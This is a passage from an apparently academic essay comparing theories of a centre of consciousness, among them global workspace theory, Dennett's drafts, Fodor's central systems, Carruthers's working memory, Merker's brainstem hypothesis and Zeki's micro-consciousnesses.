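The boundary between seen and unseen shifts. In the theorists' simulations, the threshold for ignition depends on how alert the system is and on what its neurons were doing just before the stimulus. The same faint word may therefore trigger ignition on one trial but not on the next.

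An unseen word can influence a hand movement, so global workspace theory needs an account of what ignition adds. Dehaene and Naccache's best evidence comes from Philip Merikle and his colleagues, who showed people the word RED or GREEN and then asked them whether a string of characters was red or green. Normally people respond faster when the word matches the colour. In this experiment the word was wrong three times out of four, so people could benefit from expecting the other colour. They learned to do this, and became faster when the word was wrong, but only if they could see it. When a mask hid the word, they were still faster when it matched. The hidden word could trigger a habit, but people couldn't use it in a new strategy.

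The theory generally predicts that an unseen stimulus can't change how a person carries out a task from one trial to the next. Simon van Gaal has since found that unseen stimuli can affect whether people hold back a response or switch tasks. Dehaene says the effects are minuscule and attributes them to brief prefrontal activity that falls short of ignition. He may be right, but the theory is harder to refute if failed ignition can explain any such small effect.

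### A network that learns to name colours

Dehaene and colleagues also wanted to know whether a workspace could manage a difficult task without a supervisor inside it, so for their 1998 paper they simulated the Stroop task. In this task, a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as BLUE in green ink, and has to name the ink's colour. Most people find this hard because they read the word automatically.

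The simulated network had four units for colour words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names. The word units and ink units both connected directly to the name units. The connections from the word units were stronger, since people read words more often than they name colours. The network also had a set of workspace units, with partly random connections to and from the other units.

For each ordinary excitatory unit, the programmers calculated activity as

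activity = sigmoid(*A* × *F*(*D*)),

where *A* is the sum of the unit's ordinary inputs, *D* is the sum of the signals coming down from the workspace, and the sigmoid function keeps the result between 0 and 1. *F* rises from 0 to 2 and equals 1 when *D* is zero. The workspace can therefore block a unit's ordinary input, leave it alone, or up to double it.

The network read words correctly without using its workspace. After trial 20 the experimenters switched the task to naming the ink colour, without warning, and the network made errors because it kept reading the words. Each error raised a vigilance signal that made the workspace more active. It also temporarily halved the connections between the workspace units that had just been active together, so that different combinations could take over. After about 30 trials of this search, the network settled on a combination that amplified the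 ink colour and suppressed the word. From then on, any lapse in workspace activity led to an error. With more practice, the direct connections from ink colour to name grew stronger, until the network could do the task with its workspace inactive.

Earlier models of the Stroop task had units that already represented the rule. This one learned the rule by trial and error in every run, whatever its initial connections. The simulation shows that a workspace can direct attention without anything inside it that already understands the task. The theorists also used it to make predictions for brain imaging. For example, areas rich in workspace neurons should become active when a task is new, become less active with practice, and become active again after an error. They cited existing studies in which parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex showed this pattern.

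The theorists built the limit of one content at a time into the simulated workspace, so the simulation isn't evidence for that limit. It is also a better model of effort than of awareness. The network could name a plain patch of colour without using its workspace, but a person who does this without effort is still aware of the colour. The theorists said they weren't trying to describe a conscious workspace in full.

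### Is this the Cartesian theater again?

Baars invited the comparison by calling a 1997 book *In the Theater of Consciousness*. *Metaphors of Consciousness and Attention in the Brain* (Baars, 1997) defended metaphors as a way into unfamiliar problems. In his theatre, the conscious content is in a bright spot on the stage, and the audience consists of unconscious specialists. Each takes what it can use, and none has to understand the whole show. The theatre avoids the regress of inner observers because the specialists are simpler than the person they belong to.

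Dehaene and Naccache reject the comparison for their own version. Different neurons join their workspace at different times, so it has no fixed borders, and they think no single area has to be active in every conscious state. The neurons that first represented a content go on representing it, and other areas draw on them directly, so the brain doesn't copy the content for a conscious audience. As in the simulation, random activity and selection take the place of a supervisor.

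This removes the single place and the spectator. But Dennett's definition of Cartesian materialism also includes a finish line that determines what is conscious and when, and ignition looks very much like one.

Dennett (2000) nevertheless welcomed the theory. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, he agreed that a consensus was forming around it and found its central idea in a 1959 remark by the mathematician John McCarthy about Pandemonium, an early program made of many competing "demons". McCarthy suggested that what went on within the demons might correspond to unconscious thought, and that what they shouted for one another to hear might correspond to conscious thought.

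Dennett's one important amendment was that global availability "is, all by itself, a conscious state". He thought that treating conscious experience as a further effect of global availability would bring back the theatre.

Dennett explained this through his comparison with fame. A person becomes famous when enough people know about her and act on what they know. She doesn't have to enter a special place or turn into a different substance. Similarly, a content can become conscious while staying where it is, if it gains enough influence over the rest of the brain. Dennett called this "fame in the brain". He admitted that real fame requires conscious admirers, which brain circuits are not, so he suggested that "clout" might be a better word.

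Dennett illustrated the point with a novelist called Jim. On Tuesday, Jim is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show, and the bookshops have his novel in their windows. On Wednesday, an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and people talk about nothing else for a month. Jim doesn't become famous that week, although everything that normally makes someone famous was in place. Dennett used the story to argue that fame consists of the interviews and the recognition rather than causing them, and that consciousness likewise consists of its normal effects.

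Dennett later rejected the charge that the workspace is a Cartesian theater. He argued that competing contents are integrated there and nothing converts them into another medium for display. He said that no threshold of conversion marks when a content enters consciousness, and that a draft can be identified as conscious only in retrospect.

He ruled out only the kind of threshold at which something is converted into another medium, and ignition doesn't do that. In 2000 he had accepted that the competition contains "important bifurcations or thresholds" with very different outcomes on either side. He can therefore accept that ignition occurs, but he has to deny that it marks the moment consciousness begins.

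Baars had resisted the choice between a centre and no centre from the beginning. In 1992 he and Michael Fehling replied to *Time and the Observer* with a commentary entitled "Consciousness is associated with central as well as distributed processes". The global workspace combines both kinds of process, because its specialists and neurons are spread through the brain but have to compete for a single store of limited capacity. The workspace is therefore a central channel that doesn't depend on a central place in the brain.

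### Block's objection to the consensus

Block (2001) didn't think there was a consensus. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, which appeared in the same journal issue as the papers by Dennett and by Dehaene and Naccache, he argued that the contributors were using the word "conscious" for different things. Some were asking about access consciousness and others about phenomenal consciousness. He added that in some of the experiments, "conscious" meant that people were thinking about their own perceptions, for example when they worked out why a word looked familiar.

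Block also distinguished a role from whatever fills it. Dennett identifies consciousness with the role of being globally available, so anything that plays that role is conscious, whatever it is made of. Block thought that consciousness might instead be the biological process that plays the role in humans. If so, the process could occur while the broadcast was blocked, and the person would have an experience they couldn't use or report. He gave the example of someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices a pneumatic drill and realises that it has been going for some time. She seems to have been hearing it all along, though he conceded that this could be a false memory.

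The dispute became more precise when it turned to an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. He flashed a grid of letters for about a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or most of the letters but could name only about half. When he played a tone immediately afterwards to indicate which row to report, they could usually name every letter in it, whichever row he chose.

Block concluded that the participants had experienced all the letters but lacked access to most of them. Dehaene and Naccache think that the letters were accessible but not yet accessed, and that people mistook being able to see each letter for actually seeing it. Block called this the refrigerator-light illusion, after the mistake of thinking that a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever you look. In support of this explanation, Dehaene and colleagues pointed in 2006 to *change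 blindness*, in which people who believe they see a whole scene fail to notice when an important part of it changes.

Block replied with a study by Philip Liss in which people saw up to four letters, either for 9 milliseconds without a mask or for 40 milliseconds with one. They judged the masked letters brighter and sharper, but could name only one in four, compared with three in four of the unmasked letters. Since they couldn't recall whichever masked letter they chose, Block thought the refrigerator light couldn't explain why they were convinced they had seen them all.

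The study counts against that explanation but doesn't establish Block's own. People may have had access to the brightness, the sharpness and the fact that these were letters, without experiencing each letter's exact shape. Block rejected this possibility as ad hoc. Dehaene and his colleagues said that science couldn't yet determine whether people have experiences they can't report.

### Where the workspace and the drafts part

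Despite his endorsement, Dennett disagrees with Dehaene about timing. Dehaene holds that a content becomes conscious at a specific moment, which can come well after the stimulus, and that brain recordings show when this happens. In the experiments where people missed a stimulus because their attention was elsewhere, the brain's responses to seen and unseen stimuli diverged after about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that a content gains influence gradually and that no point in the process marks the start of consciousness.

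If ignition is the start of consciousness, a researcher could in principle find out whether the brain adds the movement in colour phi after the red spot triggers ignition (an Orwellian revision) or before any ignition occurs (a Stalinesque one). Dehaene's theory makes a Stalinesque revision more likely, because it holds that a first wave of unconscious processing interprets the stimulus before a later wave ignites.

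Ignition could serve as the finish line that Dennett and Kinsbourne said was missing, but only if it makes a content available for all its uses at once and is as abrupt in the brain as in the simulations. Experiments on the timing of awareness test this. Even if both conditions hold, ignition takes time, so it couldn't put two events in order if they were only a few milliseconds apart.

They also differ over how many contents can be conscious at once. Dehaene holds that a person can consciously process only one "mental object" at a time, though it can be complex, such as a street with a ball in it. Any other object has to wait. His main evidence includes the delays that occur when people do two tasks at once. Dennett agrees that few contents become famous, but fame can go to more than one at a time. He described the brain as democratic and "somewhat anarchic", and emphasised that contents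 that lose the competition can still have considerable effects.

The workspace theory and Dennett's view differ most sharply on whether later events can determine what was conscious. Suppose a word enters the workspace and stays there for a fifth of a second, until an electrical pulse wipes out the activity before the person has said, stored or done anything with it. On the workspace theory, she was conscious of the word because it was available while the activity lasted. Dennett thought it made no sense to say that a content was conscious for a few milliseconds with none of the usual aftermath, just as it made no sense to say that a person was famous for a few minutes with none. A fifth of a second is longer than a few milliseconds, but the word still has no aftermath, so his objection applies here too.

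Dennett creates a difficulty for himself by also saying that global availability is enough for consciousness. Jim's novel was available in most bookshops, but that didn't make him famous. If availability is enough, a content can be conscious before anything has used it, whatever happens afterwards. But if a content must have actual effects to be conscious, Dennett agrees with the workspace theorists less than he suggested.

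### The driver and the workspace

The driver has braked thousands of times, so signals about something moving into her path can reach her leg without passing through the workspace. Whether she was conscious of the ball before she braked depends on what else she was doing. In laboratory experiments, ignition occurs within about a third of a second, whereas a surprised driver takes a second or more to get her foot onto the brake, so she could easily have been conscious of the ball before the car began to slow. But if she was absorbed in listening to her passenger, the ball may have stayed preconscious while practised circuits moved her foot.

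Information about the child may also have been delayed in reaching the workspace. While the ball occupied it, the driver's visual system could have registered a small figure at the kerb without her being aware of it. When the workspace became free, the information about the child entered it, and the driver could then tell her passenger about the child.

On this theory, there is a fact about whether she saw the ball or the child first, even if the two ignitions were only a fifth of a second apart. If the ignition for the ball came first and she remembers seeing the child first, her memory is wrong. There is also a fact about whether the child helped make her brake, but she can't discover it by introspection, because her preconscious perception of the child could have affected her leg before she knew anyone was there.

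## The case for a firmer centre

Global workspace theory includes a central channel, but the channel is spread across the cortex and has no central controller. Some theorists propose a firmer centre. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that what a person believes depends on systems that can draw on everything she knows. Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, places all conscious thought in a single working memory, though he denies that decisions happen there. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker locates the centre at the top of the brainstem.

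### Fodor and the systems that settle belief

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, argued that the senses, and the part of language processing that turns sounds into sentences, work as *modules*, which are largely separate mechanisms that each handle one kind of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he thought typical of modules, such as being fast, running whether or not the person wants them to, and passing on only simple results. The most important feature here is *informational encapsulation*, which means a module can't use most of what the person knows. For example, two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and people blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eyes, even if they are certain the friend will stop short.

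But the person who measured the lines doesn't believe they are unequal. Something must have compared how the lines look with her memory of measuring them. No module could have done this, because each is cut off from the information in the others. Fodor concluded that the mind also needs *central systems*, which aren't encapsulated, to settle what a person believes and plan what she does.

He compared these systems to science, where people also move from evidence to beliefs, but in public. Scientific reasoning has two properties that he thought everyday belief shares. It is *isotropic*, meaning that any fact might be relevant to any other, so even botany could bear on astronomy. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for one belief depends on the whole system of beliefs, including how simple and coherent that system is.

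The driver's visual module can detect something round moving in from the left. To conclude that a child may follow, she has to use what she knows about balls and children. She might also remember that the local school is shut today, or that a film crew has been throwing balls into this street all morning. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter.

This is also why Fodor doubted that science could explain central systems. A researcher who studies a module can specify what information goes in and then work out the steps. In a central system, anything the person knows might go in. The system would never finish if it checked every belief before reaching each conclusion. To check only the relevant ones, it would need a way to tell which were relevant, and that judgment could itself depend on anything the person knows. Fodor proposed a mock "First Law of the Nonexistence of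 Cognitive Science": the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. He didn't expect much help from anatomy either, since a system in which anything can connect with anything should have no neat pattern of connections.

So Fodor argues for a centre in only the first of the four senses, and only in a functional form. He thought information comes together in central systems, but he didn't expect to find them at one spot in the brain. His argument doesn't require that contents become conscious at a particular moment, or that the systems handle one task at a time.

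The homunculus regress doesn't start, because the modules have already done the seeing and the central systems don't do it again. In a 1968 paper, Fodor defended the use of inner agents in psychology, provided a theorist could break their work down into steps simple enough for a machine. In 1983 he pointed out that someone who knows facts from which it follows that 7 plus 12 is 19 still needs a mechanism to draw the conclusion. He compared the mechanisms that turn knowledge into behaviour to Descartes's pineal gland. He doubted that anyone could yet meet his 1968 condition when explaining how people settle on beliefs. His central systems therefore contain no homunculus, but much of the work a homunculus was meant to do remains unexplained.

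The psychologist John Morton (1985), in *Too little and too latent*, disagreed profoundly with Fodor about what central processes are like and whether anyone can study them. Morton remarked that he couldn't find in his own belief system the integrity that Fodor credited to his. The remark points to the weakness in Fodor's comparison of central processes with science. A scientific community can take decades to notice that one field bears on another, while the driver has about a second. People also hold inconsistent beliefs for years without noticing. If the driver consults only the few beliefs that come to mind, the system involved might be much simpler than Fodor feared. Fodor could still ask why the beliefs that come to mind are so often the useful ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary psychologists, unlike Fodor, have since extended modules far beyond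 perception and language, using a looser definition of a module.

On Fodor's account, the driver may have braked without using her central systems, if braking for an approaching object had become as automatic as blinking. But her visual module couldn't have produced the belief that a child might follow the ball. If she braked because of that belief, her central systems were involved, and she was right about why she braked.

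### Carruthers and the stage without decisions

Working memory keeps information in mind for a short time while a person uses it, as when she repeats a telephone number to herself. In *The Centered Mind*, Carruthers (2015) argues that all conscious thinking takes place in working memory and always has a sensory basis. The brain's attention system sends signals to areas that process sights, sounds and other sensations. These signals keep an image active after the stimulus has gone, or create one without a stimulus. The person can then rotate an imagined shape or rehearse a sentence in inner speech. In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, a summary of the book, Carruthers applies this account to every access-conscious state.

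The images can carry abstract meaning. When the brain binds a concept into an image, the person experiences both together, so she can hear herself judge in inner speech that it is time to go home. A reader of *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based* objected that people have no sense organ for the space around them as a whole. Carruthers replied that his claim allows for components of conscious thought that don't come from the senses. He accepts innate concepts that aren't sensory, but denies that they can be conscious without a sensory image to carry them.

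Most of the information that could enter working memory never does. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes someone learning vocabulary for a French class. What she reads and hears keeps triggering other memories and images unconsciously. One part of the attention system rates these for relevance to her current goals and values. They compete for the kind of attention that would make them conscious, and she remains unaware of the ones that don't receive it.

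Her goals affect the outcome of this competition, but on Carruthers's view they never enter working memory, and neither do her beliefs, judgments or decisions. These states aren't sensory, so attention directed at sensory areas can't keep them active. They work "behind the scenes" to select the images that appear, and she has no direct intentional control over them. In an interview with Scientific American, Carruthers said that people know of such states only by interpreting what is conscious, such as their visual imagery and inner speech.

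Carruthers argues that silently saying "I'll go home" is not itself a decision, though someone might object that it can be. On his account, a decision settles the matter, leaving only the action to carry out. A person could say the sentence silently and still stay where she is. It leads to action only if further, unconscious processes treat it as a commitment and she wants to keep her commitments.

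Suppose that the driver, having stopped, gets out to check on the child. On Carruthers's account, the following happens.

1. Her beliefs about the child and her concern for its safety are already active, unconsciously. They set off several images and phrases.
2. The images and phrases compete for attention, and the ones most relevant to her goals have an advantage.
3. One of them wins. She hears herself think, "I'd better see if that child's all right." Attention keeps the phrase active in working memory, which broadcasts it to the rest of her mind together with its meaning.
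4. Unconscious processes interpret the phrase as a decision, so it seems to her that she has just consciously decided to get out.
5. The real decision is a separate event. It may have come earlier and helped to produce the phrase, or it may come later, when other processes respond to the phrase. Either way, it doesn't happen in working memory.

Carruthers holds that everything she is conscious of here passes through one system of limited capacity. He doubts that decisions are conscious, because nothing in that system settles what she will do. In terms of the four senses of "centre", he therefore asserts a single channel for conscious thought but not for decision. He also denies that her own account of her reasons has special authority, since she reaches it by interpretation and may be wrong.

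Carruthers's standard for a decision is open to challenge. A committee's vote to sell a building has no effect until other people draw up the contract, but the vote is still the committee's decision. Similarly, if a silent sentence reliably commits the driver to getting out, it could count as her decision even though unconscious processes have to act on it. He could be right about every step in the sequence and still be wrong about what counts as a decision.

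Carruthers's claim that working memory holds only sensory material also faces a more empirical objection. In 2001 the neuroscientist Jonathan Wallis and his colleagues reported on monkeys that had learned to follow either of two rules, responding when two pictures matched or when they differed. While the monkeys waited, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired according to the rule, regardless of which pictures the monkeys saw or which signal had indicated the rule. The monkeys seem to have been holding an abstract rule in mind. Carruthers can reply that such neurons direct attention and aren't part of what the monkey is conscious of, but his claim then depends partly on where he draws the boundary of working memory.

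Carruthers avoids the homunculus regress in the same way as the global workspace theorists. The harder question is how the mind works unconsciously, where the beliefs, goals and decisions are. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he argued that the mind consists of a great many modules, so he can divide the deciding among them. If a single unconscious system like Fodor's did the deciding instead, it would have a better claim to be the centre than working memory, which would only display its results.

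The driver didn't need inner speech to brake. Her unconscious processes could move her foot before any image of a ball or child entered working memory. When she spoke to her passenger, she was interpreting the images she did have and the fact that she had braked.

### Merker and the upper brainstem

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) places the centre beneath the cortex, reviving a 1954 proposal by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. They treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to their patients. After 750 such operations, they were struck that removing cortex had never interrupted a patient's consciousness.

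Penfield and Jasper electrically stimulated the cortex to find areas that surgery should spare, and this sometimes set off a seizure by accident. These seizures included every kind except the complete pattern of absence epilepsy, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, often unaware of the gap. Absence seizures start in both halves of the brain at once and can involve little more than a lapse of consciousness. Penfield and Jasper inferred that they begin in a central system in the upper brainstem that integrates the work of the cortex.

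Merker argues that the brainstem could fill this role despite seeming primitive, because "higher" can mean either more sophisticated or further up the chain of control. The cortex does the more sophisticated work, but when pain or fear makes a person move despite trying to keep still, an older system has overridden the cortex.

An experiment on cats shows how easily researchers can overlook the brainstem. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side, and the cats appeared blind to everything on the opposite side. He then removed the *superior colliculus* on the uninjured side, one of a pair of structures in the roof of the midbrain that help to direct the eyes and head. The cats could now turn towards moving objects in the "blind" area and approach them, although they still couldn't tell patterns apart. The first operation had upset the balance between the two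 colliculi, and the second partly restored it. Some of the blindness that seemed to come from losing the cortex was therefore caused by a midbrain structure that could no longer work properly.

Merker adds the idea of a "selection triangle". An animal has to settle which need to meet, which target to go for and which movement to make, and each choice depends on the others. For a thirsty animal, the best waterhole depends on how tired the animal is and which way it is already running. Settling the three together saves effort, but the brain must first put needs, targets and movements into a common form. Merker thinks it does this in and around the superior colliculi, where maps for sight, hearing and touch are stacked in layers. Neighbouring regions supply signals about needs and emotions, and others supply signals about possible actions. Merker proposes that the resulting model of a body in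 a world, coloured by feelings, is consciousness in its basic form.

This would explain why some bodily functions become conscious only at times. A person doesn't usually notice her body controlling her breathing, but if her airway closes, she feels panic, because she now has to choose a target and an action.

Merker also argues from anatomy. None of the nerve cells that directly drive muscles lies above the midbrain, so the cortex can affect behaviour only through a narrow stretch of brainstem. He thinks the cortex's many parallel processes turn into one action at a time there. The narrowness doesn't prove this, because many fibres from the motor cortex run straight through the midbrain to the spinal cord and can carry signals side by side. The action could also have been chosen before the signals reached the brainstem.

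### Children born with almost no cortex

If the brainstem is enough for basic consciousness, an animal or person without a cortex could be conscious. Rats without one can groom, swim, play and mate, and even raise pups, though not as well as other rats. Merker's most striking evidence comes from children with *hydranencephaly*. They have lost most of their cortex, for example to a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors routinely classify these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

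Merker knew of only one published study that had assessed such children in good conditions. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of them and found all four conscious by ordinary neurological criteria. Merker joined an online group for parents, read more than 26,000 messages and spent a week with five of the families. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled, laughed and cried at appropriate times, responded differently to familiar people, and had favourite toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, and enjoyed it. Such children also have absence seizures, and their parents can tell when a child has "gone" and come back. Merker considers this strong evidence that the children are conscious, since a child must be conscious before they can lose consciousness.

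Most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the surviving cortex doesn't match their abilities. Some of the visual cortex often survives, but the children tend to see poorly, while the auditory cortex rarely survives and they generally hear well. This is a good answer about hearing, but it doesn't show that they consciously experience a familiar tune.

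In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, a commentary on Merker's article, the psychologist Anton Coenen (2007) agreed that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but held that phenomenal consciousness needs the cortex and the thalamus, the relay structure beneath it. The children do much more than stay awake, so "wakefulness" is too weak a description of their state. But Coenen's question remains open because they can't describe their experiences. A blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, suggested checking whether their sleep has phases like those of ordinary sleep, including the rapid-eye-movement phase linked with dreaming. That would be worth knowing, though a brain could go through such phases without dreaming.

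Another commentary, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), objected that Merker's definition leaves out self-reflection, and that nothing these children do requires self-reflection. Merker left it out deliberately because he thinks a creature can see or feel without knowing that it does, so this objection does not address his claim.

Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. Neurons in the superior colliculi respond to movement and changes in brightness but carry little information about what an object is. They allowed the midbrain a brief, basic kind of consciousness, but found it hard to imagine a conscious process without identifiable objects. Merker holds that the cortex supplies the detail. If so, most of what an adult is conscious of never comes together in the brainstem, whatever role the brainstem has in selecting it. Francisco Barceló and Robert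 Knight added that Merker had overlooked direct connections from the prefrontal cortex to the colliculi, and they put the prefrontal cortex at the top of the hierarchy of control.

Merker offered a test by predicting that one conscious content never replaces another without involving the system around the colliculi, even if the eyes stay still. He cited a 2006 brain-imaging study by Susanne Watkins and colleagues, in which people sometimes saw an extra flash because they heard an extra beep. The colliculi were more active when people saw the illusion than when they didn't, although the flashes and beeps were the same. But activity in the visual cortex also rose, so the study doesn't favour the brainstem over the cortex.

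*Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a 2020 review, called Merker's position a "distinctly minority view", because most researchers think the upper brainstem enables consciousness roughly as a power supply enables a radio to play, but it added that the evidence doesn't rule his position out. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) was harsher, and cited strong evidence that human experience requires the cortex. The question affects how doctors treat patients. In his commentary, the paediatrician Sunny Anand pointed out that people with impaired cortical function receive fewer painkillers than comparable patients, partly because doctors assume that pain requires a working cortex.

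### A finish line without a viewer

Merker argues for a centre in more of the four senses than Fodor or Carruthers does. He locates it in the brainstem. He suggests that signals from the cortex enter awareness largely by crossing a threshold in the superior colliculi, so there would be a moment when they become conscious. He also thinks the system turns parallel processing into one act at a time, which makes it a single channel. This view comes very close to what Dennett called Cartesian materialism. But Merker doesn't claim that the brainstem holds an authoritative account of why a person acted, and it couldn't put one into words.

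Merker's model doesn't need an inner viewer either. The self in his model is the point from which the brain measures directions, and experiments on where people seem to see from place it behind the bridge of the nose. Like the origin of Trehub's map, this point doesn't look at anything. Merker suggests that possible targets and actions inhibit one another until one prevails, so nobody has to choose between them and no regress begins.

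On this account, something moving in from the left became the driver's target, and its position, her alarm and the position of her body together determined what she did next. Her cortex contributed the knowledge that it was a ball and that children run after balls. The account explains her glance to the left better than her braking, because pressing a pedal is a learned skill and the colliculi are best known for turning the eyes and head. It also implies that she became aware of the child when the small figure at the kerb replaced the ball as her target.

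## The case for no centre at all

Merker's theory places a centre of consciousness in the brainstem. Other theorists think the brain has no such centre, or has hundreds. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki holds that different parts of the visual brain each produce their own conscious experience. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie extend this to every brain network that settles into a stable state. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was more interested in control, and described a mind that works with nothing in charge. Susan Hurley questioned whether the mind has a stage between perception and action that a centre could occupy.

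### Colour before motion

In the visual cortex, area V4 deals mainly with colour and area V5 with motion. An injury can therefore remove one attribute from a person's experience and leave the rest. Zeki described a woman who could no longer see movement. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she couldn't stop in time because she didn't see the level rise. She still perceived movement by touch and hearing, and the rest of her vision seemed normal.

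Some patients blinded by the loss of V1, the primary visual cortex, can still consciously see fast movement. According to *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* (Zeki, 2015), signals reach V5 in these patients by a route that bypasses V1, and the experience doesn't depend on V5 sending signals back to V1.

In *The disunity of consciousness* (2003), Zeki had already proposed that there are many *micro-consciousnesses*, such as one of colour and one of motion, each arising from activity in its own area of the brain. In his account, the brain combines them into experiences of whole objects only afterwards. He thought researchers would not find the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being conscious, while they assumed that consciousness was one thing.

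If he is right, the areas need not finish at the same time. Zeki and Konstantinos Moutoussis had tested this in 1997 with a pattern that kept switching between two colours and between two directions of movement. People had to say which colour went with which direction, while the experimenters varied the timing of the colour changes relative to the changes of direction. The answers fitted the real pairings best not when the changes coincided, but when the timing allowed for a delay in seeing motion. Zeki puts the delay at about 80 milliseconds after colour. Orientation comes about 40 milliseconds after colour, though *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* gives a figure of 63. For a colour and a direction to seem simultaneous, the direction must therefore appear on the screen first. (Zeki's review puts the colour first, which must be a slip, since the slower process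 needs the earlier start.)

Zeki infers that the visual brain has no clock that makes the fast areas wait for the slow ones. If it had one, people wouldn't pair a colour with the wrong direction of motion.

### Does the lag belong to seeing or to judging?

The experiment measures which colour and direction people pair, so the lag could arise when they make that judgement. Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston proposed an explanation of this kind in 2002. A change of direction is harder to locate in time than an abrupt change of colour, because the brain must compare the pattern's movement before and after it. When the changes come quickly, people may match a colour change with the wrong point in the movement, even if they see both attributes equally soon.

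Changing the task can help separate the explanations. If people see colour sooner, they should also tend to say that the colour change came first when they only have to judge the order of two changes. Some researchers have found this bias and others haven't. Zeki replies that if the lag depends on the task, the mechanisms behind the tasks must still take different times to finish. This reply supports the claim that the brain works asynchronously, which few people dispute, but it requires dropping the claim that people see colour before motion.

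The way the lag changes with the stimulus is better evidence for Zeki's view. Cells in V5 respond more weakly or later to movement in one direction if they have just responded to the opposite direction. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki (2014) had people pair dots moving up and down with dots that alternated between moving up and to the upper right. The second set never reversed, so it should have caused less suppression, and people did seem to see its changes sooner, as a theory about processing time predicts. This isn't decisive, because the sharpness of a turn could also affect how easily people judge when it happened.

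Recordings from monkeys are harder for Zeki to explain. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* cites measurements in macaques showing that response times differed by no more than 20 milliseconds between visual areas, which is too little to account for the lag. Signals about fast movement can reach V5 within about 30 milliseconds, before they reach V1. Zeki can answer that processing continues after a signal arrives. But he uses "processing time" to mean the time an area's activity takes to become conscious, and he admits that nobody has measured that directly.

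Dennett and Kinsbourne would object that Zeki's inference confuses when the brain represents an event with when it represents the event as happening. People's answers show which colour and which direction of motion the brain treats as simultaneous. They show that one became conscious 80 milliseconds before the other only if people judge simultaneity by comparing when their experiences occur. Zeki rejects a single point at which information becomes conscious, but he seems to assume such a point in each visual area.

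### An experience in every settled network

O'Brien and Opie published *The disunity of consciousness* in 1998, five years before Zeki's paper of the same title. They compare the usual view of consciousness to a recording made with one microphone, in which the instruments blend into a single signal. They prefer to compare consciousness to a multi-track tape, on which each instrument has its own track and an engineer can remove one without affecting the others. Someone walking in the country sees the trees, hears the wind and feels her feet hit the ground at once, and if she shuts her eyes, she still hears the wind as before.

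In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) explain what a track consists of. In a neural network, many simple units excite or inhibit one another through connections of different strengths. An input starts activity that keeps changing until the network settles into a temporarily stable pattern. They identify each stable pattern with a phenomenal experience. The knowledge stored in the connection strengths is unconscious, as is the activity before the network settles. Since the brain contains hundreds or thousands of networks, a person has many experiences at once. Experience still seems continuous because each network can settle many times a second.

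They call this a *vehicle theory* because it explains consciousness by what a representation is, whereas a *process theory* like global workspace theory explains it by what happens to a representation, such as being broadcast. On the vehicle theory, a pattern doesn't have to reach memory, speech or any other network to be an experience.

In 1998 O'Brien and Opie counted Dennett as an ally, since he also rejects a single place where experience comes together. But for him a draft is not conscious apart from its effects. In a commentary printed with O'Brien and Opie's 1999 article, Dennett and Chris Westbury asked whether stable patterns that played no discernible part in guiding behaviour would be experiences just because they were stable, and if so, why. They also doubted that stability belongs to a network by itself, since a network may run through a complicated cycle and be stable only relative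 to another network that samples it at the right moments.

The vehicle theory also conflicts with experiments in which people seem to understand words they never consciously perceived. In a 1972 study, Lackner and Garrett had people paraphrase ambiguous sentences played to one ear while the other ear received words that favoured one meaning. These words influenced the paraphrases, but nobody could report anything systematic about them afterwards. O'Brien and Opie suggest that people's attention slipped to the other ear, so they were briefly conscious of the words and then forgot them. Later experiments with better control of attention failed to find the effect. Richard Corteen, who had helped to develop the method, wrote in 1986 that he had never been sure his own subjects lacked "some momentary awareness" of what they heard.

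This is a reasonable criticism of those experiments, but it leaves O'Brien and Opie relying on Orwellian revision. If a masked word produces a stable pattern, they must say that the person experienced the word and immediately forgot it. Dennett and Westbury agree with them that psychologists distinguish too sharply between unconscious processing and conscious experience that is immediately forgotten. But Dennett thinks there is no fact about which of the two occurred, whereas the vehicle theory requires one.

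Other commentators thought the theory counted too much as conscious. Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez pointed to stable patterns in the light receptors of the eye that nobody seems able to become aware of. Max Coltheart imagined a trainspotter who has just identified a train when he notices an aircraft above it. On the vehicle theory, the trainspotter may be conscious of both, although he attends only to the aircraft. Coltheart replied that he is only ever conscious of one thing at a time. He also suspected that O'Brien and Opie had merely relabelled as "unattended" the representations everyone else calls "unconscious". That isn't quite fair, because O'Brien and Opie believe there is something it is like to have unattended representations. But Coltheart is right that they need an account of attention, and that a mechanism that can enhance only one pattern at a time would look like the kind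 of process they were trying to do without.

### Builder, Wrecker and no overseer

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is more about how simple parts could produce intelligent behaviour than about what experience is. He calls the parts *agents*. Each agent does something that requires no intelligence, and groups of agents, called *agencies*, do more complicated things.

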